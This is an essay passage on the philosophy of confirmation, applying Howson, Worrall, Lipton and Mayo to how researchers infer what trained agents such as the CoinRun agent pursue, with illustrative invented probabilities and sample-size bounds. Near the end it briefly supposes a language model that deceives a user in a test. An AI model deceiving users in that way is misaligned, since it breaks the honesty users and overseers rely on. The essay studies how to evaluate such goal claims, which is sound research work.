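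Some statisticians never saw a problem here. In the comments on Error Statistics' *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), Bill Jefferys argues that "the probability of E" has no meaning until one says what information it is relative to. This approach suits goal hypotheses because we can specify the information as the training record and the layout of the test level. Given that information, the probability that an agent with a certain goal would run past the coin is the same whether or not we have watched the recording.

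Entanglement can still lead to double counting. Many people who study trained agents have heard about the CoinRun result, and it has probably made them more willing to believe that agents learn to go in a direction instead of toward an object. If they start from that opinion and then update on the result, they count it twice.

### The CoinRun test in numbers

Suppose the CoinRun agent has one of three possible goals, and that, based on the training record alone, their probabilities are those in the second column below. All the figures are invented. An agent pursuing the coin has a 0.1 chance of running past it, since it may not recognise a coin away from the wall. An agent pursuing either of the other two goals has a 0.9 chance of running past the coin, rather than 1, since it may bump into the coin on its way.

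| Goal | Prior probability | Probability of running past the coin | Prior × probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand end | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Reach the coin | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Reach the wall | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The agent runs past the coin. The products add up to 0.42, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The right-hand end was half as probable a goal as the coin before this result, and is now more than four times as probable.

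These figures don't depend on when anyone wrote a hypothesis down. A researcher who proposed before the test that the agent was pursuing the right-hand end should now give that hypothesis a probability of 0.64, and so should a colleague who hadn't thought about the agent's goal until they saw the recording. So should someone who picked the right-hand end by rolling a die, because the prior of 0.3 reflects how well the training record supports that goal, not how the person came to think of it.

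The table shows that the result made the right-hand end and the wall each about twice as probable, at the expense of the coin. The right-hand end is still three times as probable as the wall, as it was before the test. One could object that the result doesn't support the right-hand end, because the wall explains it equally well. Alan Musgrave defended a view of this kind in 1974, on which evidence confirms a theory only if the theory's best current rival does not also entail it. Worrall replies that Newton's theory would then have lost support from the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift in the direction of the Earth's axis, as soon as Einstein's theory accounted for it too. He concludes that such a fact supports both theories but doesn't help decide between them, as the probabilities in the table illustrate.

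A researcher who thinks of the wall only after the test has a harder task. Before the test, they had split their credence between the right-hand end and the coin in the same one-to-two ratio, giving 1/3 and 2/3. The result then raised their credence in the right-hand end to 0.82. Once they think of the wall, they must estimate what probability it deserved on the training record alone. If that probability is 0.1, their credence in the right-hand end falls to 0.64, the same as everyone else's. Knowing the result may tempt them to set the wall's prior too high, but this would be a mistake about the prior and would not change what the result supports.

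### Goals with adjustable parts

Howson argues that even if timing is irrelevant, fitted hypotheses often seem worse because they tend to start with lower priors. Fitting often means using the data to set an adjustable quantity in a general hypothesis. The specific version implies everything the general one does and more, so it can't be more probable and is normally less probable. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* describes how Newton's theory would yield Mercury's orbit if the Sun were flattened by just the right amount. Someone who found Newton's theory as plausible as Einstein's should still have found Newton's theory with exactly that much flattening less plausible.

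Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top right-hand corner. In test mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it turns aside for cheese up to five steps from its route, but ignores cheese further off and carries on to the corner. One hypothesis is that it values both the cheese and the corner, in an unknown ratio. The more it values cheese, the further it will go out of its way, and we assume that limits of one, three, five, seven and nine steps are equally likely. A rival hypothesis is that the agent wants only cheese, and goes to the corner because cheese is usually there. We know that the agent can see exactly five steps ahead, so the rival hypothesis implies a limit of five steps and has nothing to adjust.

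Give each of these hypotheses a prior of 0.1, and leave 0.8 for everything else, on which the result has a probability of 0.1.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of a limit of five steps | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only cheese, sees five steps | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Values both, ratio left open | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Values both, ratio set to give five steps | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 |
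| Anything else | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

(The third row is part of the second, so it isn't counted separately in the total.) The rival started five times as probable as the fitted hypothesis and remains so, because both imply the same behaviour. The numbers also illustrate a general result of Howson's. If the data fix an adjustable quantity and the general hypothesis is otherwise independent of them, the fitted version ends up as probable as the general hypothesis was at the start, here 0.1. If the general hypothesis and the rival also have equal priors, the rival gains 1/P(E) times as much probability as the fitted version. Here P(E) is 0.2, and the rival gains 0.4 while the fitted version gains 0.08.

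Howson is willing to call this extra gain a virtue of prediction. But a hypothesis gets the gain because it had nothing to adjust, even if a researcher thought of the hypothesis only after watching the agent. Even with this gain, a hypothesis can end up less probable than a fitted one if it was implausible enough to begin with. If "wants only cheese" had started with a probability of 0.01, the fitted two-goal hypothesis would have ended up twice as probable as that one.

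The same reasoning applies to the function that Rohin Shah constructed to fit any behaviour. If the 1,024 functions for ten left-or-right choices are equally plausible, any particular course has a probability of 1/1,024 under the general claim that the agent maximises one of them. Suppose that a straight run to the right has a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis that the agent is heading for the right-hand end. Such a run then favours that hypothesis over the general claim by more than 900 to 1. The function chosen afterwards fits the run perfectly, but its prior was only 1/1,024 of the general claim's, so we can reject it regardless of when it was written down.

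Howson gives a more absurd example to show that a perfect fit is not enough for support. Suppose we toss a coin 100 times and then hypothesize that the observed number of heads came up and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis gives the observed number a probability of 1, far higher than the hypothesis that the coin is fair does, but nobody would say that the tosses support it.

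### Worrall's conditional support

Setting the ratio made the five-step version of the two-goal hypothesis five times as probable, but left the probability that the agent values both cheese and corner at 0.1. John Worrall's account of fitting begins from this difference between a general claim and its specific versions. Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation Post Hoc Monsters and Novel Predictions* quotes Worrall's complaint that any core idea can be built into some theory with the right consequences. If having those consequences were all that counted, evidence could never give us reason to prefer one core idea to another.

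Worrall illustrates his answer with sodium light, which makes a pattern of light and dark fringes when it passes through two narrow slits. The wave theory doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the fringes. For anyone who already accepts the wave theory, the fringes are excellent evidence for that wavelength. But they are no reason to accept the theory itself, because physicists used them to set the wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support. If the theory, with the wavelength now fixed, correctly implies the result of a single-slit experiment, that result gives unconditional support both to the version with that wavelength and to the wave theory itself.

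Fitting a hypothesis to known results can still be legitimate. Worrall mentions Adams and Leverrier, who devised a theory specifically to explain known oddities in the orbit of Uranus. He allows that fossils give conditional support even to a version of creationism adapted to fit them. Such support is worth only as much as the independent case for the general theory.

In 1978 Worrall claimed that the results used to construct a theory don't support it at all. Howson replied that this doesn't follow from the examples, because data that don't support a general theory may still support the version fitted to them. Worrall largely concedes this when he distinguishes conditional from unconditional support. But Howson still focuses on how probable the fitted version is, and Worrall on whether the evidence favours the idea behind it. Worrall's question usually matters more for finding out what an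 agent is pursuing.

If we assume that the agent in the maze values both things, the levels that set the limit at five steps show how much it values each. But they aren't evidence that it values both, because a limit of five steps had a probability of 0.2 under the two-goal claim, no higher than its probability without assuming that claim.

Further levels can give better evidence. We could put some cheese three steps from the agent's route but behind glass, so that the agent can see it but has to walk twelve steps to reach it. If the agent values both things in the ratio we have set, it should carry on to the corner, because it goes no more than five steps out of its way. If it wants only cheese, it should go round the glass. Suppose it carries on to the corner, and this had a probability of 0.9 on the two-goal hypothesis, 0.1 on "wants only cheese" and 0.4 on everything else. The probability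 of the two-goal hypothesis then rises from 0.1 to 0.3, while that of "wants only cheese" falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Since the first set of levels eliminated every other ratio, all of this new support goes to the general claim as well as to the five-step version.

It isn't always obvious which levels set the ratio. Suppose a researcher fits the limit to a hundred levels at once, when ten would have been enough. The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee that one limit will work for all hundred, and an agent that wandered at random would have no such limit. The other ninety levels are therefore evidence for a stable trade-off between cheese and corner, even though the researcher used them. This agrees with Worrall's view that the support a result gives depends on whether the theorist needed it, not on whether they used it, so anybody assessing a fitted goal should ask how much of the data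 was needed to set its adjustable parts. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that it matters whether the data came before or after the hypothesis.

### What the ideal reasoner knows

Howson attributes his calculations to an imaginary robot, borrowed from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, which reasons by the rules of logic and probability. The robot has a complete list of hypotheses and knows how plausible each was before the evidence and how probable each makes the evidence. If we had the same information about a trained agent, we would learn nothing more from the fact that somebody had predicted its behaviour.

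Howson admits that nobody can work out exact priors, but this hardly mattered for general relativity. The evidence favoured it so heavily that any prior that was not tiny would have led to the same conclusion, and he was content to take one from expert opinion. The CoinRun result, by contrast, favours the right-hand end over the coin by only 9 to 1. With priors of 0.1 for the right-hand end, 0.8 for the coin and 0.1 for the wall, the posterior for the right-hand end would have been 0.35, the same as for the wall, instead of 0.64. Running a hundred levels of the same kind might add little to running one, because an agent that pursues the coin but fails to recognise it away from the wall will probably fail in every level.

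Roger White considers evaluators who are thoroughly familiar with a theory's content and all the independent evidence for it. Douglas and Magnus concede that prediction seems to matter very little from such a position, but they reply that no scientist is ever in it. They fault the imagined position rather than scientists' respect for predictions.

That reply makes prediction valuable only as a substitute for missing information, so it does not save strong predictivism. But someone who reads that an agent is pursuing a certain goal is missing a lot of information. They see the hypothesis and how well it fits, but they usually can't see how many other goals the author tried first, which assumptions about the agent's eyesight or beliefs the author changed, or whether the reasons given for the goal had seemed convincing before the result came in.

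## Does the risk of fudging justify trusting fitted goal hypotheses less?

A reader who can't see how an author arrived at a hypothesis may still know whether the author knew the result before forming it. The philosopher Peter Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, argued that this is worth knowing because people who already have a result tend to fudge. They bend the hypothesis to fit the result, often without noticing, and make it less plausible.

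Lipton first rejected two more familiar arguments for trusting fitted hypotheses less. Critics often dismiss these hypotheses as ad hoc. If that means "purpose-built", the critic is only repeating that somebody built the hypothesis to fit. If it means "poorly supported", the critic has assumed what they needed to show. Lipton also denied that only predictions test a hypothesis, for much the same reason as Howson, because different data would have refuted the fitted hypothesis too.

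He thought a third argument was probably sound but limited. People who make predictions can choose which ones to check, so they can pick those that would support their hypothesis most. A researcher can build a CoinRun level in which the coin, the wall and the right-hand end are all in different places, while somebody working from old recordings has to hope that one of them shows such a level. Predictions therefore tend to be better evidence. But this doesn't show that a particular recording would have supported a goal hypothesis more if somebody had predicted the behavior in it.

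The fudging argument is meant to show that we should trust fitted goal hypotheses less. We want a hypothesis to fit a lot of varied evidence, and also to be simple and agree with what we already believe. It is hard to achieve both, though either is easy alone, since a list of everything the agent did fits all the evidence, and a hypothesis that needn't fit anything can be as simple as we like. A researcher who already has awkward evidence can complicate the hypothesis to fit it better. A researcher who doesn't have the result wouldn't know which complication to add, and so will use the simplest version. If the result then agrees with that version, the hypothesis is both simple and accurate.

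Lipton compares this to a double-blind drug trial, in which neither the doctor nor the patients know who is getting the drug. The doctor judges the patients' progress more reliably without knowing what they are supposed to find.

### Phlogiston and the two kinds of support

Some eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning substances give off a component called phlogiston. But some substances gain weight when they burn. Friedrich Gren and others suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, so that a substance becomes heavier by losing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as an example of fudging, because the suggestion conflicted with the belief that nothing has negative weight and with the knowledge that many things get lighter when they burn.

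Anybody can see this conflict without knowing when the chemists weighed their samples, so it isn't obvious why the order should matter. Lipton answers by distinguishing actual support, which is how well the evidence supports a hypothesis, from assessed support, which is how well a scientist thinks it does. Somebody who has worked hard to reconcile a theory with a result may sincerely find the reconciled theory coherent when it isn't. Their colleagues may judge it more accurately, but they are fallible too. If they know that the author had the result first, they have some reason to suspect that the author's assessment is too favourable. The order of events doesn't change the actual support, which makes Lipton a weak predictivist.

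### Four ways to save a goal

Suppose a researcher, Nora, has told her colleagues that the CoinRun agent wants the coin. Then she moves the coin, and the agent runs past it to the right-hand end of the level. She can keep her hypothesis in at least four ways.

She can add an exception and say that the agent wants coins unless they are away from a wall. Barnes gives a similar example in *The Paradox of Predictivism*. Someone believes that all bread is nourishing, learns that the bread from one region of France is poisonous, and concludes that all bread is nourishing except the bread from there. The new claim fits every known case but seems fishy. Nora's exception has a more specific fault. It explains why the agent ignores the coin but not why it carries on to the end of the level, so she needs another clause for that.

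Nora can attribute a convenient false belief to the agent, such as the earlier one that coins are always at the right-hand end. This is the most defensible of the four, since the coins were there in training, and she can test it. If the level continues after the agent reaches the end and finds no coin, an agent that wants one should turn back and look for it. If the agent just stands against the wall, Nora may be tempted to add that it believes the coin has disappeared.

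Nora can say that the agent wants the coin but isn't skilled enough to get it. However, the agent gets past obstacles as well as it did in training, so it would have to be clumsy only with coins that are away from the wall. This is the same exception about walls, restated as a lack of skill. A clumsy agent would also jump at coins and miss, so she could look for failed attempts in the recordings.

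Finally, she can describe the agent's goal more vaguely, as completing the level. In training, that meant touching the coin, but now she takes it to mean reaching the end. Before the test, "complete the level" could have meant either, so it should have given running past the coin a probability of perhaps 0.5. "Reach the right-hand end" gave it 0.9, so the result favours that hypothesis by 9 to 5. If Nora lets the result decide what completing a level means, she will think her hypothesis implied the result all along and overlook this disadvantage.

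Popper would not have called all four of these ad hoc. He used the term for a hypothesis introduced to explain a particular difficulty that nobody can test independently. The false-belief hypothesis is not ad hoc in this sense, as long as Nora rejects it when the agent fails to turn back. "Complete the level" is ad hoc until she says what would count as not completing one.

A hypothesis that looks like a desperate rescue can still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the neutrino, an unseen particle Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 because energy seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. Physicists detected it in 1956. So a researcher who saves a goal hypothesis by attributing a false belief to the agent may be right, and we need to ask how probable it was, before the test, that the agent held that belief.

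### What a fudge does to the numbers

In the earlier CoinRun calculation, the priors were 0.3 for the right-hand end, 0.6 for the coin and 0.1 for the wall, and an agent that wanted the coin had a 0.1 chance of running past it. We can treat that chance as the probability that such an agent has the false belief Nora needs. Suppose 0.1 is the right figure given the training record, but Nora has watched the agent run past the coin and finds the belief so natural that she sets its probability at 0.5.

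| Goal | Posterior if the false belief has a probability of 0.1 | Posterior if Nora sets it at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand end | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Reach the coin | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Reach the wall | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The first column of figures shows the actual support and the second shows Nora's assessment of it. Her arithmetic is correct, but she now thinks the coin is the most likely goal, when the result should have cut its probability from 0.6 to 0.14.

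Suppose a reader has no opinion about the false belief and would normally accept a researcher's estimate. If Nora had published her estimate of 0.5 before the test, the reader would have given the coin a probability of 0.45. Since she published it afterwards, the reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the result raised her estimate from 0.1. The reader's own estimate is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, which gives the coin a probability of 0.36. The difference between 0.45 and 0.36 comes entirely from knowing when Nora made her estimate.

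This discount applies only to readers who depend on Nora. A reader who knows enough about how networks recognise objects to see that 0.1 is right should give the coin a probability of 0.14 in either case.

### Goals invented after the result

Nora might instead give up on the coin and look for a new goal. She notices the tall wall at the end of every level, which she hadn't considered before. The training record supports a prior of only 0.1 for the wall, but it now seems obvious to her, so she gives it 0.4. She divides the rest between the right-hand end and the coin in the same ratio as before, giving them 0.2 and 0.4. The wall's final probability is then 0.62, instead of the 0.21 it would have had with a prior of 0.1.

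Lipton's argument doesn't quite cover this case, because Nora hasn't complicated the hypothesis to make it fit. "The agent is heading for the wall" is as simple as "the agent is heading for the coin", and has no exceptions or added beliefs. The only problem is her confidence in it, and she chose her prior after she knew what the hypothesis had to explain.

Barnes's account fits better. He calls a scientist unvirtuous if the probability they publish for a theory doesn't match their own evidence and background beliefs. People who accommodate a result may feel social pressure to endorse a theory whatever its merits, and evaluators who give more credit to predictions are protecting themselves against scientists who give in to that pressure. Researchers who fit goal hypotheses seem to face it too, since a paper that identifies what an agent wants is more interesting than one that reports unexplained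 odd behaviour.

Nora could correct for this by blinding her colleagues, as in a double-blind trial. She could give colleagues who haven't seen the test the training record and a list of ten possible goals, including the wall, and ask them how probable each one is. The test result can't bias them towards the wall, even though nobody thought of the wall until after the test. The list has to contain other unusual goals, or they will guess which one she is interested in.

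### Fudging before the result

Lipton says that somebody making a prediction has no motive to add anything unnatural to the hypothesis, because they don't know what result it will have to fit. This is true of exceptions and false beliefs, which have to match a particular result, but a researcher can make a hypothesis vague without knowing the result. A researcher who predicts that the agent "will try to complete the level" can claim success whether it goes to the coin or to the end of the level. Predictions protect against this form of fudging only if they specify where the agent will go.

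A predictor may also have fudged the hypothesis to fit earlier data. Suppose Nora adopts the exception about walls and then predicts that the agent will leave its path to fetch a coin from beside a wall on a high ledge. She added the exception to fit the first test, but the second could still refute it. If the agent fetches the coin, the exception deserves more credence, even if its origins are dubious. A second test with coins in the open would not have checked the exception, because it was designed for such levels.

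Attachment to a theory can distort a prediction in a similar way. Someone who has long argued that agents learn to want whatever earns them reward will probably choose auxiliary assumptions that make the coin look like the likely goal. Not knowing the result doesn't remove this bias, though it does mean the prediction could fail.

Predictors can also fudge the data. If Nora had predicted that the agent would run to the right-hand end, she could leave out levels where it got stuck, or count stopping a few steps short as arriving. Syrjänen cites a 2017 survey by Motyl and colleagues in which 58% of social and personality psychologists admitted that they had at least once dropped data after checking how this would affect the results, and 84% admitted to selectively reporting the studies that worked.

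Lipton called this problem observational fudging in a later book. He replied that accommodation is still worse, because someone who accommodates can fudge both the theory and the observations. Syrjänen accepts that this can happen but doubts that it often does, since a researcher who can change the theory has less need to tamper with the observations. That seems right, and it means that accommodation mainly risks a fudged theory, while prediction mainly risks fudged observations.

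Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation has an advantage here. If a scientist designed a hypothesis to fit existing data, the data are less likely to have been manipulated to suit the hypothesis. This advantage could matter for hypotheses about an agent's goal when only one company can run the agent and it publishes a summary of the results. It matters less for an agent like the one in CoinRun, because anyone with a copy can rerun the same levels and count. Rerunning the levels would show whether Nora had left some out, but not whether she had set the prior for the wall too high. So when others can run the agent, the risks of accommodation are harder to check than the risk of manipulated data.

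Some people do suspect predictors of bias. In *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023) asked 101 people about two doctors who had seen the same patient. The first doctor named a disease and correctly predicted which three of twenty routine tests would come back positive. The second named a different disease after seeing the results. When the participants explained their probability judgements, 29 favoured the first doctor's diagnosis, 13 favoured the second's and 59 had no preference. Six of the 13 said the first doctor had been looking for confirmation.

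That suspicion was misplaced, because every patient at the hospital had the same tests. It would be more reasonable to suspect a researcher who predicts an agent's behaviour and then chooses the test levels. The participants were members of the public judging an invented case, so the study is weak evidence of how researchers read one another's papers. But it suggests that many readers don't apply Lipton's discount unprompted.

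### When can readers see a fudge?

Syrjänen argues that evaluators don't need the discount, because they can see the damage fudging does to a theory. Lipton gave no example of a fudged theory that fooled scientists. Shaw, a journal editor writing about management research in 2017, found contorted theories, loosely defined concepts and measures that didn't match the theory in papers whose hypotheses were made up after the results were seen. He warned authors that such papers tend to get rejected. Rubin wrote in the same year that reviewers can recognise these faults whether or not they suspect how the hypothesis came about.

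The phlogiston case supports Syrjänen's side. Barnes reports that many chemists, including some who believed in phlogiston, found the idea of negative weight very unconvincing. They could see what was wrong with it from its content. Barnes also points out that in a historical case like this the evidence was either predicted or accommodated, not both, so we can't compare the chemists' reaction with what they would have thought if someone had predicted the gain in weight.

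However, the editors' confidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers never find out about the fudges they miss. That confidence also comes from fields where reviewers know what a natural hypothesis looks like, and no one has comparable experience of what trained agents want.

Syrjänen's other main argument is that fudged hypotheses do limited harm because they apply to few cases. Rubin's example is the claim that prejudice increases self-esteem only among black women aged 50 or more. Believing that would mislead few people about much. The argument works for Nora's exception, which concerns only coins away from walls, but "the agent wants to complete the level" applies to every level. And if she persuades people that the agent wants the coin but fails to recognise it, they may spend months improving its ability to recognise coins when it had never learned to pursue them.

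Syrjänen concludes that the remedy for bad accommodation is more evidence and greater openness about methods, and that prediction offers little beyond these. More evidence would help with Nora's hypotheses, but the useful evidence would come from levels that test the clause she added, such as those where a coin is beside a wall or where the agent has time to turn back. Those results would count as predictions, because she didn't use them to write the clause. So even on Syrjänen's view, a fudged goal hypothesis has to make predictions before we can trust it.

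Syrjänen grants that prediction has an advantage when a model is too complicated to inspect. Climate scientists adjust some quantities in their models until the output matches past records, and often can't tell whether it matches because the model represents the climate well or because its errors cancel out. If the model also matches records they didn't use, the first explanation is somewhat more likely. Even then, a model adjusted under present conditions may go wrong when there is much more carbon dioxide in the air. Syrjänen considers the advantage modest.

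Readers can easily inspect a one-sentence goal hypothesis and see that Nora has added a false belief to it. But they can't see how likely the agent is to hold that belief, because that depends on the agent's network, which is as hard to interpret as a climate model. If the hypothesis is itself a computer model with thousands of adjustable numbers fitted to the agent's choices, readers can't inspect the hypothesis either.

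How easily readers can detect a fudge depends on how Nora made it. They can see an exception in the wording, and can check the training record for why the agent would have learned it. If she has wrongly blamed a failure on incompetence, they can find out from the agent's results on tasks of similar difficulty, provided she has published them. To check a false belief she has attributed to the agent, they need to run it in new levels. They can tell that she has made the goal vaguer only if someone recorded the original wording. And if she has set the prior of a simple goal too high, they can't tell from the hypothesis at all.

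Most of these checks are harder to do on language models. Suppose a model usually refuses to deceive users but deceives one in a test, and a researcher concludes that it "values honesty except when a user would be harmed by the truth". The developer may not have published the training examples that would show whether the model could have learned that exception. If outsiders also can't run the model in new situations, they can judge the exception only by its wording and the researcher's confidence, and they should trust it less than if the researcher had stated it before the test.

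## How much does choosing the goal after the result weaken the evidence?

Fudging makes a single hypothesis worse. But a researcher can also go through a long list of candidate goals, without complicating any of them, and keep the one that fits the result. Even if nothing is wrong with any goal on the list, a long list will probably contain one that fits by luck. We can calculate how probable that is if we know how long the list was.

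### A thousand goals in ten mazes

Suppose we put an agent in ten mazes. Each contains two objects that differ in features such as colour, size and shape, and the agent goes to one of them. A goal hypothesis such as "it wants the larger object" predicts which one it will choose in each maze. If size has nothing to do with the agent's choices, the prediction will still be right about half the time. The probability that it is right in all ten mazes is 1/2 to the power of 10, or 1/1,024. If a researcher had stated only this goal before the test and it matched all ten choices, luck would be a poor explanation.

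Another researcher watches the ten mazes first and then goes through 1,000 goals. All of them are false, and they are independent, meaning that how some of them fare tells us nothing about the others. Each goal fails to match all ten choices with probability 1,023/1,024, so the probability that every goal fails is

(1,023/1,024)^1,000 = 0.376.

This researcher therefore has about a 62% chance of finding at least one goal that fits perfectly, even though the agent is pursuing none of the thousand goals on the list.

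Once we consider the priors, this agrees with Howson's view that a result supports a hypothesis equally well however somebody arrived at it. If the true goal would certainly match all ten choices, a perfect match multiplies the odds on any goal by 1,024, whether a researcher chose that goal beforehand or found it in a search. A goal that had a probability of 0.1 on the training record ends up at 0.99. But a thousand rival goals can't have an average prior above 1/1,000, because their probabilities add up to at most 1, and a goal with that prior ends up at just over 0.5. Someone who knew the priors could ignore the search, but we rarely know them for a newly trained agent, so a long list of candidates is a useful warning that the matching goal's prior may be low.

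More data can make up for the evidence lost by searching for a goal after seeing the result. In twenty mazes, a false goal matches every choice by luck about once in a million times, so a search through 1,000 such goals finds a match only about once in a thousand times.

### How many mazes does a search cost?

Real agents make mistakes, so even the right goal will miss some choices. Suppose a goal matches 80% of the choices a researcher has observed. The researcher wants to know how far this is from the true rate, which is the share the goal would match over all mazes of the same kind. Hoeffding's inequality, published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1963, gives a limit. For n mazes chosen independently, and any margin t,

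P(observed rate is off by t or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

With a margin of 0.15, 2t² is 0.045. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05:

2e^(−0.045n) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(40)/0.045 = 81.98.

A researcher who stated one goal in advance therefore needs 82 mazes.

If the researcher instead picks the best of 1,000 goals, the winner is likely to be one that luck has favoured. To trust its rate, the researcher needs to be confident that none of the thousand rates is off by 0.15 or more. The union bound helps here. It says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. We can therefore multiply Hoeffding's limit by 1,000:

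1,000 × 2e^(−0.045n) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(40,000)/0.045 = 235.5.

The researcher now needs 236 mazes. The same calculation for other lists gives:

| Goals on the list | Mazes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82 |
| 2 | 98 |
| 20 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 236 |
| 1,000,000 | 389 |

(Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, because it holds whatever the true rate is. The usual normal approximation would ask for about 43 mazes for one goal and 183 for a thousand.)

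The number of mazes needed rises slowly, by about 51 each time the list of goals becomes ten times longer, but the increase matters when data are scarce. With only 82 mazes, the margin for the best of 1,000 goals is 0.25 instead of 0.15. If the observed rate is 80%, the true rate could then be as low as 55%, only slightly better than a coin toss.

The union bound holds even if the goals are not independent, and real goals seldom are. "It wants the larger object", "it wants the taller object" and "it wants the object that fills more of its view" pick out the same object in most mazes, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If a list of 1,000 goals consisted of twenty groups of near-synonyms, 149 mazes would be a more reasonable requirement than 236. In the ten-maze test, the chance of a lucky match would fall from 62% to about 2%.

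The goals' predictions can also overlap less than independent predictions would. Ten choices between two objects have 1,024 possible outcomes. If these were all equally probable and each of the 1,000 goals predicted a different one, the chance that some goal would match the result would be 98%. If all 1,000 goals predicted the same outcome, it would be 0.1%. We can therefore learn little from the number of goals on a list until we know how much their predictions differ.

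### A thousand forecasts and one winner

This arithmetic doesn't depend on when the goals were chosen. Suppose a thousand researchers each write down a different false goal before the ten-maze test, and a journal publishes a forecast only if it matched all ten choices. If the goals are independent, the chance that at least one forecast qualifies is again 62%. The successful forecaster didn't know the result and didn't fudge anything. But a reader who doesn't know about the other 999 forecasts will think the chance of this success by luck was one in 1,024.

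The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses "hunting" to mean searching through several hypotheses and reporting the winner. The hunter may or may not have thought of the hypotheses in advance (Mayo 1996, *Hunting and Snooping*). The hunter's report misleads because it presents the winner as if it were the only hypothesis tested.

A single laboratory can do the same by writing down twenty goals, running the test and reporting only the goal that matched best. By the table above, it needs 149 mazes to be as sure of that goal's match rate as a researcher who chose between two goals after seeing 98 mazes. So a goal fitted from a short list can have better support than a goal predicted from a long one.

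### Severe tests

Mayo's account of severe tests explains why only some searches are harmful. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), Mayo says that a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false.

A hypothesis can meet this standard even if somebody built it to fit the data. In *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (1996), Mayo imagines averaging her logic students' scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and getting 1121. The hypothesis that their average is 1121 is fitted to the scores, but the procedure could not have produced a false one. Giere had argued that a fitted hypothesis is bound to match the data no matter what. Mayo replies that "no matter what" could mean "whatever the data are" or "whether or not the hypothesis is true". Her hypothesis is bound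 to match in the first sense but not the second, and a fit is worthless only if a false hypothesis could easily have achieved it.

The SAT scores entail the hypothesis, which covers only the students whose scores were used. Mayo therefore adds an opinion poll in which 45% of a sample approve of the president, and the pollster concludes that between 42% and 48% of the population do. The pollster built this range around the data, but used a method that gives the right range 95% of the time. The calculation that 82 mazes were needed works in the same way. Taking the match rate from the data does no harm because the researcher had already fixed the goal.

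Searching for a match after the result doesn't always weaken the evidence. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, recalls how somebody dented her 1976 Camaro. She searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent and found one, and the police had its driver back into her car again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The number of cars she checked hardly matters, because a car that hadn't hit hers would almost never have matched so well. By contrast, each of the thousand goals in ten mazes had a one in 1,024 chance of matching by luck, so nearly one lucky match would be expected on average.

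Mayo's example of a harmful search is a study from the late 1940s of how parents trained their infants. Freudian psychologists thought that certain ways of weaning and toilet training helped children develop well. The researchers compared many kinds of training with many later traits. They found, for instance, that children weaned gradually more often had "high social standards", and that children who were bladder-trained late tended to bite their nails less. They ran 460 tests of statistical significance, at a threshold that a chance difference passes 5% of the time. Eighteen passed, and eleven of those agreed with the Freudian account.

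If infant training had no effect on anything, we should expect 5% of the 460 results, or 23, to be significant, which is more than the study found. Someone who read only about weaning and social standards would not know this. In a smaller example, Mayo supposes that researchers test twenty possible effects of breastfeeding and report only the one that passes the 5% threshold. If none of the effects is real and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Mayo therefore gives the reported effect a severity of about 0.36, compared with 0.95 if the researchers had tested nothing else.

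Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, doubted that a single definition of severity could count the harmless cases as severe tests and exclude the harmful ones. In their example, Marsha measures her desk with a tape and reports that it is 150 centimetres wide, give or take one. If severity depends on the probability that she would report some width that fitted her measurement, the test was not severe, because she was certain to do so. If we consider only the figure of 150, the test was severe. But by that standard the test of gradual weaning was also severe, because a single correlation named in advance would seldom pass by luck.

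Mayo answered that we should ask how often the whole procedure produces a false report. Marsha's rarely does, because she would have reported 200 centimetres if the desk had been that wide, whereas a search through hundreds of correlations often does. This seems a good answer, but it requires us to know the procedure, which is hard to establish when somebody has been looking for an agent's goal.

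### Goals that nobody wrote down

Suppose a researcher watches the ten mazes and thinks of only one goal, "it wants the larger object". If the agent had gone to the smaller objects, the researcher would have thought of "it wants the smaller object", and if it had gone to the red ones, "it wants red things". On Mayo's account, we have to count every hypothesis the procedure could have produced, including those that never occurred to anyone because the agent behaved differently, so we can't get the number from the researcher's notes.

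Auxiliary assumptions also increase the number of hypotheses. Five goals, combined with four accounts of what the agent can see and three of how skilled it is, make sixty hypotheses. A researcher who tries all sixty needs 173 mazes, although the paper may mention only the five goals.

Mayo found, contrary to her earlier assumption, that in many cases statistics has no general method for calculating how choosing a hypothesis from the data changes the risk of error, even when the problem is entirely statistical. We therefore probably can't calculate this change exactly for hypotheses about an agent's goal.

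Readers can instead ask how many goals someone would have to try before luck became a serious explanation. With 53 independent false goals, there is a 5% chance that at least one matches perfectly in ten mazes. Somebody could try that many in an afternoon. With twenty mazes, it takes more than 50,000 false goals to reach the same 5% chance.

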